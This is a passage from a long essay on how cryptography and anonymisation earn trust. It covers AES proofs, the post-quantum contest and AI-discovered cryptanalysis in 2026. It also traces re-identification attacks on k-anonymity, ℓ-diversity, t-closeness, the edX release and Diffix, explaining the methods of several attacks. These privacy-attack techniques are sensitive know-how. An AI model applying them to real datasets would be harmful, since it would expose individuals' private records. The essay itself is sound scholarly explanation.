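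Some theorists reacted angrily. Oded Goldreich wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such claims, and accused the pair of misunderstanding the aims of theoretical research. Jonathan Katz called a related article by Koblitz "snobbery at its purest". Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory and argued that theorists and practitioners both misread what proofs cover. The critics' examples are real, but Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's proof only because there was a written argument to check. The knapsack system's designers had offered no such argument, so anyone who doubted the system had to find an attack.

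### What AES has instead

AES has a much narrower proof. Daemen and Rijmen showed that any path a differential attack could follow through four rounds must involve at least 25 active S-boxes. No outcome at any of these S-boxes has a probability above 2^-6, so the whole path has a probability of at most 2^-150. An attacker can never collect enough pairs to notice it, because there are only 2^128 possible blocks. This proof covers only the basic form of one method of attack. For protection against other attacks, people rely on the simplicity of the design, which makes it easy to study, and on a quarter of a century of failed attempts to break it.

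Proofs still matter a good deal to how people use AES. On its own, the cipher always turns the same block into the same output under a given key, so a picture encrypted block by block keeps a visible outline. Real systems use AES inside a procedure that mixes in a value that never repeats. In 1997 Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, Eron Jokipii and Phillip Rogaway proved that several such procedures are semantically secure, as long as the cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers can therefore concentrate on whether AES's output looks random, instead of attacking every program that uses AES in this way. Dwork and Francis can both cite modern encryption in support of their views because it uses proofs for the procedures around the cipher and public attacks to test the cipher itself.

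Spare strength protects against advances that nobody can predict from proofs or public attacks. The last three of the ten rounds in 128-bit AES are there in case someone improves on the seven-round attacks. Nobody can calculate how many spare rounds are enough. Aumasson argued in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that nine rounds in total would do.

### The cycle still runs: the post-quantum contest

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and ECC. Nobody has built one, but in 2016 NIST began a contest to find replacements, and it accepted 69 entries the following year. Daniel J. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) found that researchers had broken nearly half of them, counting an entry as broken if its smallest version was easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key. A quarter of those still unbroken after the first round of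 study had been broken since.

Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a scheme for digital signatures (which prove who sent a message), dated from 2005 and was one of three finalists in its category. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in 53 hours on a laptop. On 5 July NIST chose its first winners and kept SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, as a candidate for further study. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

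SIKE was proven to meet the stronger definition that Bleichenbacher's attack had made popular. The proof assumed that a particular problem about elliptic curves was hard, but it wasn't. The scheme required each party to publish extra points on a curve, and Castryck and Decru combined these with a theorem from 1997 to find the secret. Without the extra points, the problem still appears to be hard. The knapsack system had failed in a similar way forty years earlier.

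NIST issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, also for signatures, relies on different mathematics. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### What AI systems found in 2026

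In 2026 public attacks began to include ones found with AI models. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that sped up the seven-round attack on AES, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, this took the model about 60 hours. No system in production used HAWK, so the contest exposed the weakness before it could cause harm. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green's view that there could be no better time for this ability to arrive, since the world is replacing its public-key methods.

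On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the basis of the new standards. The main result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices, the more efficient kind. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the NIST standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions this way, so the attack is much less effective than known ones. It matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than people believed when designers enlarge one particular dimension of the lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that dimension fixed and grow in another way. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but does not know whether they will ever make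 the real standards easier to break.

The most worrying findings are still secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, according to a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) added that the two companies' researchers had found the weaknesses separately and that none of them affects NIST's post-quantum standards.

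Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected methods. According to Tsai, Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, says his company received a briefing and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or ECC is at risk. If he is right, the weakness is in the hard problems behind the public-key systems, where a security proof gives no protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their methods unpublished and restricted access to the findings. They say they are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Goldwasser, who co-invented semantic security, supports part of this approach. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, since their operators need time to respond.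 She opposes slowing the research itself, because a mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and an adversary could make the same one. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in encryption, but her argument does not depend on it.

The US government seems to be moving the other way. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this research. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the NSA has proposed security clearances for any further work and wants to see the findings first. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, complains that users know too little to plan and warns that a rushed migration could disrupt important systems.

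Withholding the methods is easier to defend than withholding the names of the affected systems, since operators need the names to decide what to replace first. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge which ciphers are strong. Anthropic and OpenAI say that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, but outsiders can't take account of attempts they never hear about. CIRG has asked the laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. A laboratory could publish most of that without describing any successful attack.

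### Five conditions

Proof, public attack and spare strength all helped, but none was enough alone. SIKE had a proof and more than a decade of public study, yet it was broken in an afternoon. The break did little harm because of the circumstances in which it happened. Five conditions account for most of encryption's success.

1. People agree on what counts as a break. The games provide a common test, and the attacker in the strictest ones is deliberately powerful. For a cipher like AES, an attack counts as a break if it beats trying every key, even if nobody could ever run it. When Castryck and Decru published code that recovered SIKE's secret keys, SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. Partial results are harder to settle. Green notes that anyone can run code that breaks a scheme outright, whereas even a computer-checked proof of a speed-up needs experts to confirm that it proves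 the right statement.

2. Designs are open, and outsiders can attack them without hurting anyone. Beullens and the SIKE attackers used test keys on their own computers and exposed nobody's messages. Microsoft had even offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a small version of SIKE's problem. The secrecy of December 2026 marks the limit of this condition, since publishing an attack on a system already in use can do harm.

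3. A security margin is cheap. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in AES takes 14 rounds instead of 10, or about 40% more work, and it squares the number of possible keys. The condition holds less well for RSA. By NIST's estimates, the same step there means going from a key of 3,072 bits to one of 15,360, which makes decryption roughly a hundred times slower. The high cost of long RSA keys was one reason people moved to ECC.

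4. Users can replace a failed scheme. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried out SIKE on real web traffic, but they combined it with ECC so that an attacker would have to break both. Its collapse three years later therefore did not expose that traffic to anyone who could break only SIKE. CIRG recommends such combinations, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. Replacement protects only future messages, though. Adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

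5. Users and authorities move when a scheme fails. In December 2026 the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites use widely, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving has its own risk, and Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are all relatively young. Users are often much slower than this. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack on SHA-1, a method that browsers relied on to check that websites were genuine. The main browsers stopped accepting it only in 2017, the year in which researchers in Amsterdam and at Google carried out an attack in full.

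## How were rules for anonymising records broken and replaced?

Anonymisation also has a history of broken schemes and replacements. One line of it starts with a medical file released in Massachusetts in the 1990s and continues through a series of rules for coarsening records. Attackers found a way round each rule, usually within a few years.

### Files without names

The Group Insurance Commission bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. It held records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred details for each medical visit. Because the records had no names, the commission believed they were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. To find Governor Weld's record, Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where he lived. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had his birth date,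 three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputes how much the voter list proved. Many Cambridge residents were not on it, and an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones thinks Weld was identifiable only because he was a public figure whose hospital stay had been in the news. This is a fair reason to doubt that the match was certain, but it should not reassure patients much, because news stories can also be used to identify people in medical records. Sweeney later used them this way in a study of Washington State's hospital records.

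Sweeney's figure of 87% meant that 216 million Americans, like Weld, probably had a unique combination of details, though Golle's later figure was lower. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) cites a similar result from the 2010 census, in which 44% of people had a unique combination of age, sex and census block, a small area often the size of a city block.

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, also relied on removing names. In 2006 it published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced each name with a number but left the films, the star ratings and the dates. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published an attack on the file in 2008. Their program takes a few facts that an attacker might know about someone's viewing and scores every subscriber on how well their ratings and dates fit those facts. Films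 that few people have rated count for more, because sharing an obscure documentary is better evidence than sharing a blockbuster. The program reports a match only if the best score is well above the second best.

Narayanan and Shmatikov first tested the program on facts drawn from the file itself. An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could identify 99% of subscribers. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to identify 68%. They then tried the public ratings of about fifty users of the film site IMDb, and found two whose best matches in the Netflix file scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate. Most of the fifty were probably not in the file, because Netflix had published the records of fewer than a tenth of its subscribers. A match reveals every film a person rated privately on Netflix,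 which may hint at their politics or religion.

### Hiding each person in a group

Sweeney responded to the Weld attack with k-anonymity, which she developed with Pierangela Samarati. A published table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on all its quasi-identifiers. Data holders usually achieve this by making these values less precise and deleting the records that still match too few others.

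Imagine a clinic that publishes a file of 1,000 patients, ten of whom (1%) have HIV. The clinic chooses k = 3 and treats postcode and age as the quasi-identifiers. It drops the last digit of each postcode and puts ages into ten-year bands. Ten of the rows look like this:

| Row | Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011* | 20–29 | HIV |
| 2 | 1011* | 20–29 | HIV |
| 3 | 1011* | 20–29 | HIV |
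| 4 | 1011* | 30–39 | Flu |
| 5 | 1011* | 30–39 | Asthma |
| 6 | 1011* | 30–39 | Diabetes |
| 7 | 1011* | 30–39 | Migraine |
| 8 | 1011* | 40–49 | Stomach ulcer |
| 9 | 1011* | 40–49 | Gastritis |
| 10 | 1011* | 40–49 | Stomach cancer |

Anyone who matches a voter list against this table finds at least three candidates for each person, so Sweeney's method for finding Weld would fail. The rule works as defined, provided that the data holder has correctly guessed which details an attacker can look up. Sweeney explicitly assumes this, which is plausible for a voter list but unrealistic for the Netflix file, because a subscriber might have mentioned any film to a colleague.

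Sweeney wrote that her work on k-anonymity sought "to primarily protect against known attacks", and she described three ways to defeat it. In one, a data holder publishes two versions of the same table, one with exact postcodes and vague ethnicities and the other with vague postcodes and exact ethnicities. If the rows are in the same order, an attacker can match them and recover both exact details. Shuffling the rows prevents this. The other two attacks also combine releases, and Sweeney's remedy was to base every later release on the first one, which works only if the same organisation makes all the releases.

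### A group with one diagnosis

Ben is 24, lives at postcode 10115 and has been to the clinic. A neighbour who knows this can see that his record must be row 1, 2 or 3. All three patients have HIV, so the neighbour learns that Ben does too. In *ℓ-Diversity* (2006), Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues showed that this homogeneity attack was a practical problem. They produced k-anonymous versions of a US census extract with 45,222 records, coarsened no more than necessary, and looked for groups in which everyone fell into the same salary class. With k = 5, eleven of the twelve versions contained such groups, which exposed 382 people on average. Even with k = 50, all five versions contained them. The data had only two salary classes, which made the attack easier.

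Machanavajjhala and colleagues also described an attacker who uses general knowledge to rule out some diagnoses. A coworker might know that someone in rows 4 to 7 has no trouble breathing and eats plenty of sugar, which leaves flu and migraine as the possible diagnoses.

The replacement rule, ℓ-diversity, requires the sensitive values in each group to be "well represented". In the simplest version, each group needs at least ℓ different values. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. It requires −Σ p log p to be at least log ℓ, where p is each value's share of the group. To be sure of someone's diagnosis, an attacker then has to rule out at least ℓ − 1 other diagnoses.

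If the clinic adopts the simple version with ℓ = 2, rows 1 to 3 break the rule, so the clinic merges them with rows 4 to 7 in one age band, 20–39. The new group has five different diagnoses among seven people. On the entropy measure, it is as diverse as a group with 4.4 equally common diagnoses, far above the required 2.

This rule is stricter than k-anonymity. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, it might look like a natural replacement that always improves privacy. Ben's neighbour can no longer be certain of his diagnosis, at least without thinking about why the clinic changed its age bands.

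### Diverse but revealing

The merged group still reveals a lot. In the whole file, 1% of patients have HIV, but in this group three of the seven people do, or 43%. The neighbour now has good reason to suspect Ben. The four people in their thirties are worse off than before. The k-anonymous table had shown that none of them had HIV, but now each appears to have a 43% chance of it.

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, call this a skewness attack. Their example is a group with 49 positive test results and one negative. By any measure of ℓ-diversity, it is exactly as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, although almost everyone in the first group is infected. They also describe a similarity attack, which works on rows 8 to 10. The three diagnoses there are different, so the group is 3-diverse, but anyone who finds a patient there learns that the patient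 has a stomach problem.

The rule can also be too strict. In a file of 10,000 people of whom 1% test positive, every group would need at least one positive result, so there could be at most 100 groups. Yet the other 99% tested negative, and few of them would mind others knowing that.

Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of their distribution in the whole table. They reason that anyone who publishes a table intends readers to learn the overall distribution, so a privacy rule should limit only what readers learn about an individual beyond that.

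They measure the distance as the least effort needed to reshape one distribution, pictured as a heap of earth, into the other. Moving earth between similar values takes little effort. If salaries in a table run from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000, a group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has a distance of 0.375 from the whole table, while a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of only 0.167. This matches the intuition that the low-paid group reveals more.

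The clinic's merged group fails this test. If we count only whether people have HIV, the group's distance from the whole file is 0.43 − 0.01 = 0.42. With t = 0.2, the clinic would have to keep merging until the group had at least 15 people. But three people with HIV in a group of 15 is still 20%, or twenty times the rate in the file. Li and colleagues admit this weakness. Their measure treats a rise from 1% to 11% the same as a rise from 40% to 50%, though the first multiplies the rate by 11 and the second by 1.25. They wanted a better measure but had not found one.

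### Working backwards from the method

The next attack used the data holder's choice of which groups to merge. In the 2-diverse version of the clinic's table, rows 1 to 7 share the age band 20–39. Someone who knows which local people used the clinic can count three patients in their twenties and four in their thirties. Patients in their forties still have a ten-year band, so the clinic must have had a reason to merge the two younger groups, probably that everyone in one of them had the same diagnosis. That group cannot have been the four people in their thirties, because no diagnosis appears four times in the merged group. So the three people in their twenties must have shared a diagnosis, and the only one that appears three times is HIV, which means Ben's neighbour can again be certain of his diagnosis.

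Wong, Fu and colleagues described this kind of reasoning in their 2007 paper *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing*. It works because data holders coarsen their data no more than they have to, in order to keep it useful. An attacker who knows this can ask what would have forced each change. Wong and colleagues showed that t-closeness and several other rules were vulnerable to the same attack.

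They compare their attack with timing attacks on encryption, in which an eavesdropper measures how long a computer takes to reply. If a program never takes longer than necessary, its running time reveals something about the secret it is working on. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used this to recover a web server's private key over a network within hours, and software makers responded by disguising the timing. Wong and colleagues proposed a similar disguise for data. They choose the groups without looking at the sensitive values, so that the choice cannot reveal them, and take extra precautions afterwards. They report that the drawbacks are small.

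Kerckhoffs told cipher designers in 1883 to assume that the enemy knew the method, but anonymisation researchers were still working out what that meant more than a century later. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010) proposed coarsening methods designed to withstand an attacker who knows the algorithm. Cormode, Li and colleagues, in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* (2010), thought the danger was manageable. They found that a large class of algorithms was immune to this kind of attack, and that even with an algorithm chosen for its weakness, the attack increased the attacker's confidence by at most a small constant factor. Their result concerns what an attacker can infer about sensitive values when the quasi-identifiers are coarsened, so it did not cover the attack that Cohen published in 2022, which recovers the coarsened details themselves.

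### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

All these rules apply to one table at a time, but people visit more than one hospital. Suppose a man of 43 who lives at postcode 10115 goes to the clinic and then to a nearby hospital about the same complaint. In the clinic's table, his record is one of rows 8 to 10, which list a stomach ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer. The hospital also publishes a 3-anonymous table, where he is in a group aged 35–44 whose diagnoses are pneumonia, a broken wrist and stomach cancer. Both groups are 3-diverse. But only stomach cancer appears in both, so his employer, who knows he went to both places, can work out his diagnosis.

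Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, measured how often this works. They drew two samples with 5,000 people in common from each of two census databases, one of 30,162 people and one of 70,187. They anonymised the samples separately, then looked for occupations that appeared in both of a person's groups. With k = 5, they learned the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the smaller database and about 60% in the larger one. They narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer occupations for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively.

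The test favoured the attacker in several ways. Each person had the same occupation in both samples, whereas two hospitals may record different diagnoses for the same patient. The attacker also knew who was in both samples and could find each person's group. Some anonymisation methods make the group harder to find, but for one that replaces a group's details with their average, a simple guess was right about 70% of the time. Larger groups reduced the damage. Ganta and colleagues did not call the result a flaw in the earlier rules, because the designers never intended them for independent releases. But a hospital cannot find out what other organisations will publish about its patients, now or later.

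Both ℓ-diversity and t-closeness did better than plain k-anonymity in these tests but still allowed considerable breaches. Two groups containing the same person can each have varied values but only one value in common, which can reveal that person's value. Ganta and colleagues proved that differential privacy does not fail in this way.

The stricter rules also made the data less useful. In the larger database, requiring k = 10 produced groups of 45 people on average. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised that average to about 450, and combining k = 10 with t-closeness at t = 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300. Researchers can learn little from such large groups about how occupation varies with age or education. Li and colleagues had reported only a small loss of quality with t = 0.2, but their test used the smaller database, which has 14 occupations rather than 247.

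Each new rule was a real but narrow improvement, designed to stop the attack that came before it. Sweeney's rule stopped simple linkage, ℓ-diversity stopped attackers from reading off a diagnosis that a whole group shared, and t-closeness limited how far a group could differ from the rest of the file. But all three only set conditions on a single published table, so they do not limit what an attacker can work out from how the data holder made it or from someone else's table. When cryptographers found their definition of security too weak, they gave the imaginary attacker more power and required a proof of security against that attacker, whereas the rules' designers mostly added another condition on the table.

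### Leaks when every column is coarsened

Defenders of k-anonymity still had one good answer to these attacks, which exploit a column, such as diagnosis, that the data holder has left exact. If the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier and coarsens them all, everyone in a group has an identical record, with no exact diagnosis to read or compare. The distinctions between k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness then disappear, and the data holder no longer has to guess which columns an attacker might know. Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago noticed that nobody had tested this argument.

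His attack starts from the same weakness as the minimality attack. In a table of four people, the columns record whether each is old and whether each is rich. One person is old and rich, one is old and not rich, and two are neither. The least destructive way to make the table 2-anonymous on both columns is to hide one answer for each of the two old people:

| Old | Rich |
|---|---|
| Yes | hidden |
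| Yes | hidden |
| No | No |
| No | No |

If both of the old people had been rich, or neither had, the data holder could have published their answers and still met the rule. The data holder hid the answers, so exactly one of the two people must be rich. The attacker has therefore recovered the whole table without any side information.

Cohen calls this downcoding because it reverses the coarsening of the data. An attacker might turn "postcode 9101*, income $75,000–150,000" back into "postcode 91010, income $125,000–150,000". Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, the usual k-anonymity methods cannot prevent this. The proof covers every method that is hierarchical, meaning it coarsens values in fixed steps such as city, state and country, and minimal, meaning it never coarsens a group of records further than the rule requires.

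In one of his examples, k = 10 and 100 people each have a long row of measurements. The people fall into ten clusters, centred on 130, 260 and so on up to 1,300. Most people's measurements are all very close to the centre of their cluster. One person in ten is erratic, with about half their measurements more than 6.6 from the centre. The data holder may publish a measurement as "near the centre", "away from the centre" or just "somewhere in this cluster".

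If a cluster has exactly ten people, one of them erratic, the data holder must make all ten rows identical. In columns where the erratic person is near the centre, so is everyone else, and a minimal method publishes "near the centre"; in the other columns it has to publish "somewhere in this cluster". An attacker who sees the vaguer entry can therefore infer that the erratic person was away from the centre on that measurement and the other nine were near it, and can fill in the column for all ten people.

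The attacker can also tell that there was only one erratic person, because two would have made about three-quarters of the columns vague instead of half. That person's pattern of near and away is like a series of coin tosses. Forty measurements allow about a trillion possible patterns, so almost certainly nobody else has the same one.

When k = 10, about one cluster in twenty has the right make-up, so the attack exposes roughly 5% of the people in a large file of this kind. Cohen also constructed a more artificial kind of data from which the attacker can recover every value in every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

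These results also bear on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which does not apply to truly anonymous data. One test of whether data are anonymous is whether anyone can single out a person in them. Cohen and Kobbi Nissim had already shown that an attacker could write descriptions of people in a k-anonymous file so specific that each would fit almost nobody in the general population. But at best only about 37% of those descriptions matched exactly one record, and the attacker could not tell which ones did. With downcoding, an attacker can produce many such descriptions at once and be nearly certain that each picks out a different person in the file.

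The theorem proves that some data are vulnerable, but not how common such data are. It requires a file with many columns and data that fall into clusters suited to the steps in which the data holder coarsens them. Cohen answers that even a contrived example proves that k-anonymity depends on an unstated assumption about the data, and that an analyst who groups similar records before coarsening them might create the right conditions by accident. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that k-anonymity always protects people if every column is a quasi-identifier, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether its own file is at risk.

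Downcoding also depends on minimality, the assumption that the software coarsens records no more than it needs to. Cohen lists seven free software packages for this kind of de-identification, and as far as he knows, none of them guarantees a minimal result. He had not tried his attack on their output. Occasional extra coarsening would spoil the attacker's reasoning, but nobody has worked out how much is enough, and all of it makes the data less useful. Cohen left open whether anyone could carry out downcoding on a published file.

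### The edX students

Cohen's attack on a published file was simpler and used linkage. Harvard and MIT had released records of 476,532 students on 16 courses from edX, their online learning platform, to help outside researchers. Defenders of de-identification had dismissed the targets of earlier attacks as badly prepared, but that was hard to do here because professors with expertise in privacy had supervised the work and the universities' lawyers had guided it. The team chose k = 5 to comply with US law on student records and also required some diversity in the final grades.

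The team made the file 5-anonymous on each student's combination of courses. Separately, for each course, it did the same for gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts. It never checked all these details together, although it accepted that any of them might be public. On the full combination, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Many students had left some details blank, but even if every blank counts as a possible match, 9,125 students remained unique.

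The file did not even meet its own standard, because the team coarsened the combinations of courses first and then deleted rows while dealing with the other details. The deletions left 245 students with a combination of courses that nobody else in the file had.

Forum posts could also identify students. Every student on a course could see who had posted and how often, and 120 students had a unique set of post counts across their courses. Any of the 20 students who had enrolled in all 16 courses could have identified all 120 and looked up their grades.

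The team had also left out certificates of completion, even though edX was working with LinkedIn to let students display them on their profiles. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn's recruiting tools. He picked 135 students who had no blanks in their records and whose certificates, with at most one other detail, made them unique, then searched for profiles that listed the same certificates. He found three matches and estimated that each was 90–95% likely to be right. He could not confirm them because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students. All three had enrolled in at least one other course and not finished it, which people do not usually mention on a professional profile.

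Three out of 135 is a low success rate, and Cohen had started with the easiest cases. But he attributes this more to blanks in the original data than to k-anonymity, and he could see only part of LinkedIn with his subscription. He counted 333 students who were exposed in the same way, each with an unfinished course and a combination of certificates and personal details that matched nobody else. When he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

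## What happened when new privacy schemes were opened to public attack?

The attacks on Governor Weld's record and the edX file were uninvited and involved real people's data. In the contest that produced AES, by contrast, cipher designers published their designs and let rivals attack them before anyone relied on them. The designers of two newer privacy schemes have tried the same approach. In 2017 the company Aircloak began paying people to attack Diffix, its system for answering questions about a database. In 2020 the inventors of InstaHide, a method of disguising images, published some disguised images and challenged others to recover the originals. Researchers have also attacked synthetic data, which replaces real records with artificial ones that imitate them.

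### Diffix and its noise

Diffix returns only counts, averages and similar statistics, but these can still expose people, as Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018) explain in *Diffix-Birch*. For example, a university database might refuse any question about fewer than five people. An analyst asks how many people work in the computer science department and how many of them are men, and gets 34 and 33. The database would have refused to count the women, but subtraction shows that there is one. The analyst can then ask for the total salaries of the department and of the men, and subtract to find hers.

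A data holder can make the subtraction inexact by adding a random number, known as noise, to each answer. But if the noise is different each time, an analyst can repeat a question many times and average the answers to get close to the truth. Around 1980 Dorothy Denning and colleagues suggested calculating the noise from the question itself, so that the same question always gets the same answer. They also saw that an analyst could get fresh noise by rewording the question without changing its meaning, for instance by adding "and is under 1,000 years old".

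Diffix therefore adds two random numbers to its answer for every condition in the question. One depends only on the wording of the condition, and the other also depends on exactly which people match the whole question. Each has a standard deviation of 1, so it falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. A count of people who are male, aged 37 and living in ZIP code 48828 has three conditions, so it gets six random numbers, which together shift the answer by about two people on average. Diffix also hides counts below about four, and varies that cut-off slightly so that a hidden count reveals less.

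Aircloak let analysts ask as many questions as they liked. According to Cohen and Nissim's *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2019), it also reported that CNIL, the French data protection authority, had found that Diffix delivered "GDPR-level anonymity".

### The bounty

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Entrants could query five datasets through Diffix. They also received full documentation and complete copies of the data, so a successful attack told them nothing new about anyone. According to Francis, entrants could ask to see the source code, though nobody did, and they informally agreed to give Aircloak up to 12 months to fix a weakness before they published it.

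To decide what counted as a break, the company scored each attack on two numbers. The first measured how much the attacker improved on an informed guess. If C is the share of the attacker's claims that are correct and S is the share that guessing would get right, the score is (C − S)/(1 − S). Suppose 90% of the people in a database live in the same ZIP code. An attacker who names that ZIP code for everyone is right 90% of the time but scores 0, while one who is right 95% of the time scores 0.5. The second was the number of details the attacker learned divided by one more than the number they already knew. An attacker who had to know a million details to learn one would earn little.

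According to an interview with Francis on CNIL's website, *We can achieve very good anonymity and still provide useful analytics*, 35 people or teams requested accounts and entrants sent over 30 million queries. Two teams succeeded. Apostolos Pyrgelis and colleagues trained a program to work out whether someone's movements were in a location database. It correctly identified 50 of the 62 people who were in it, but needed about 32,000 queries for each person and an exact record of where they had been. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim recovered part of a bank's loan table.

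### Recovering the loan table

The table held 827 real loans from a Czech bank, each with a borrower's number and a status from A to D. Cohen and Nissim assumed the borrowers' numbers were known and tried to find out which loans had status C. They asked Diffix to count the C loans in thousands of random groups of borrowers. Each answer gave them an equation with a small error.

For example, suppose Diffix reports 1.2 loans with status C for borrowers Ann and Bill together, 0.9 for Bill and Cara, and 2.1 for Ann and Cara. If Ann and Cara have status C and Bill does not, the true answers are 1, 1 and 2, and the errors add up to only 0.4. No other combination fits as well. A computer can do the same for a hundred borrowers in seconds with linear programming, a standard method. The more questions the attacker asks, the less the errors matter. Nissim had proved a general version of this result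 with Irit Dinur in 2003.

Diffix adds noise for each condition in a question, so an attacker who listed a random group borrower by borrower would get an answer too noisy to use. Cohen and Nissim therefore needed a short formula that picked out about half the borrowers haphazardly. One such formula doubles the borrower's number, raises the result to the power 0.7 and uses the third decimal digit. The calculation gives 414.562 for borrower 2744 and 414.668 for borrower 2745, so a question about borrowers whose third decimal digit is below 5 includes 2744 and leaves out 2745. Cohen and Nissim produced 3,500 different groups by changing the multiplier, the power and the decimal place.

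They first tried this on the 73 borrowers numbered between 2000 and 3000, and then on three other ranges. Although the noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4, they correctly determined the status of all 455 borrowers. More noise would not have protected the borrowers much better. In their simulations with 100 borrowers and 2,550 questions, accuracy stayed above 95% until the standard deviation reached 7.

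Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns where most values each belong to only one person, such as borrower numbers. Francis did not think this was a great burden on analysts, but he warned that later fixes might be.

Aircloak ran a second bounty in the summer of 2020, and Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got round the new rule. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how they did it. A table of taxi rides gave the latitude of each pick-up to six decimal places, the last four of which are practically random. Diffix did not treat this column as identifying, partly because many rows had a latitude of zero. The team narrowed the table to about 450 rides with different latitudes and applied the same kind of formula to them. They worked out with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by cash or card. They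 also recovered social security numbers one digit at a time, getting about 90% of them entirely right.

This time Aircloak banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues praise the company for its openness but note that an attacker might find another source of randomness in the data. They warn that the cycle "may never terminate".

### What the noise gave away

While the first bounty was still running, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) published a different kind of attack, which uses Diffix's noise as evidence about the underlying data. They expanded on it that summer in *When the Signal is in the Noise*.

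Suppose Bob is the only person aged 37 in his ZIP code in a medical database, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the ZIP code do not have HIV, then asks the same question but excludes anyone aged 37. If Bob has HIV, neither question counts him, so both count the same people. Most of the random numbers added to the answers are then identical and cancel out when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob does not have HIV, only the first question counts him, so every random number that depends on who is counted changes.

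One subtraction is weak evidence, so the attacker repeats it with added conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. The difference stays almost the same each time if Bob has HIV and varies much more if he does not. His status leaks through the part of the noise that depends on who matches the question, which Diffix's designers had added to stop attackers from subtracting one answer from another.

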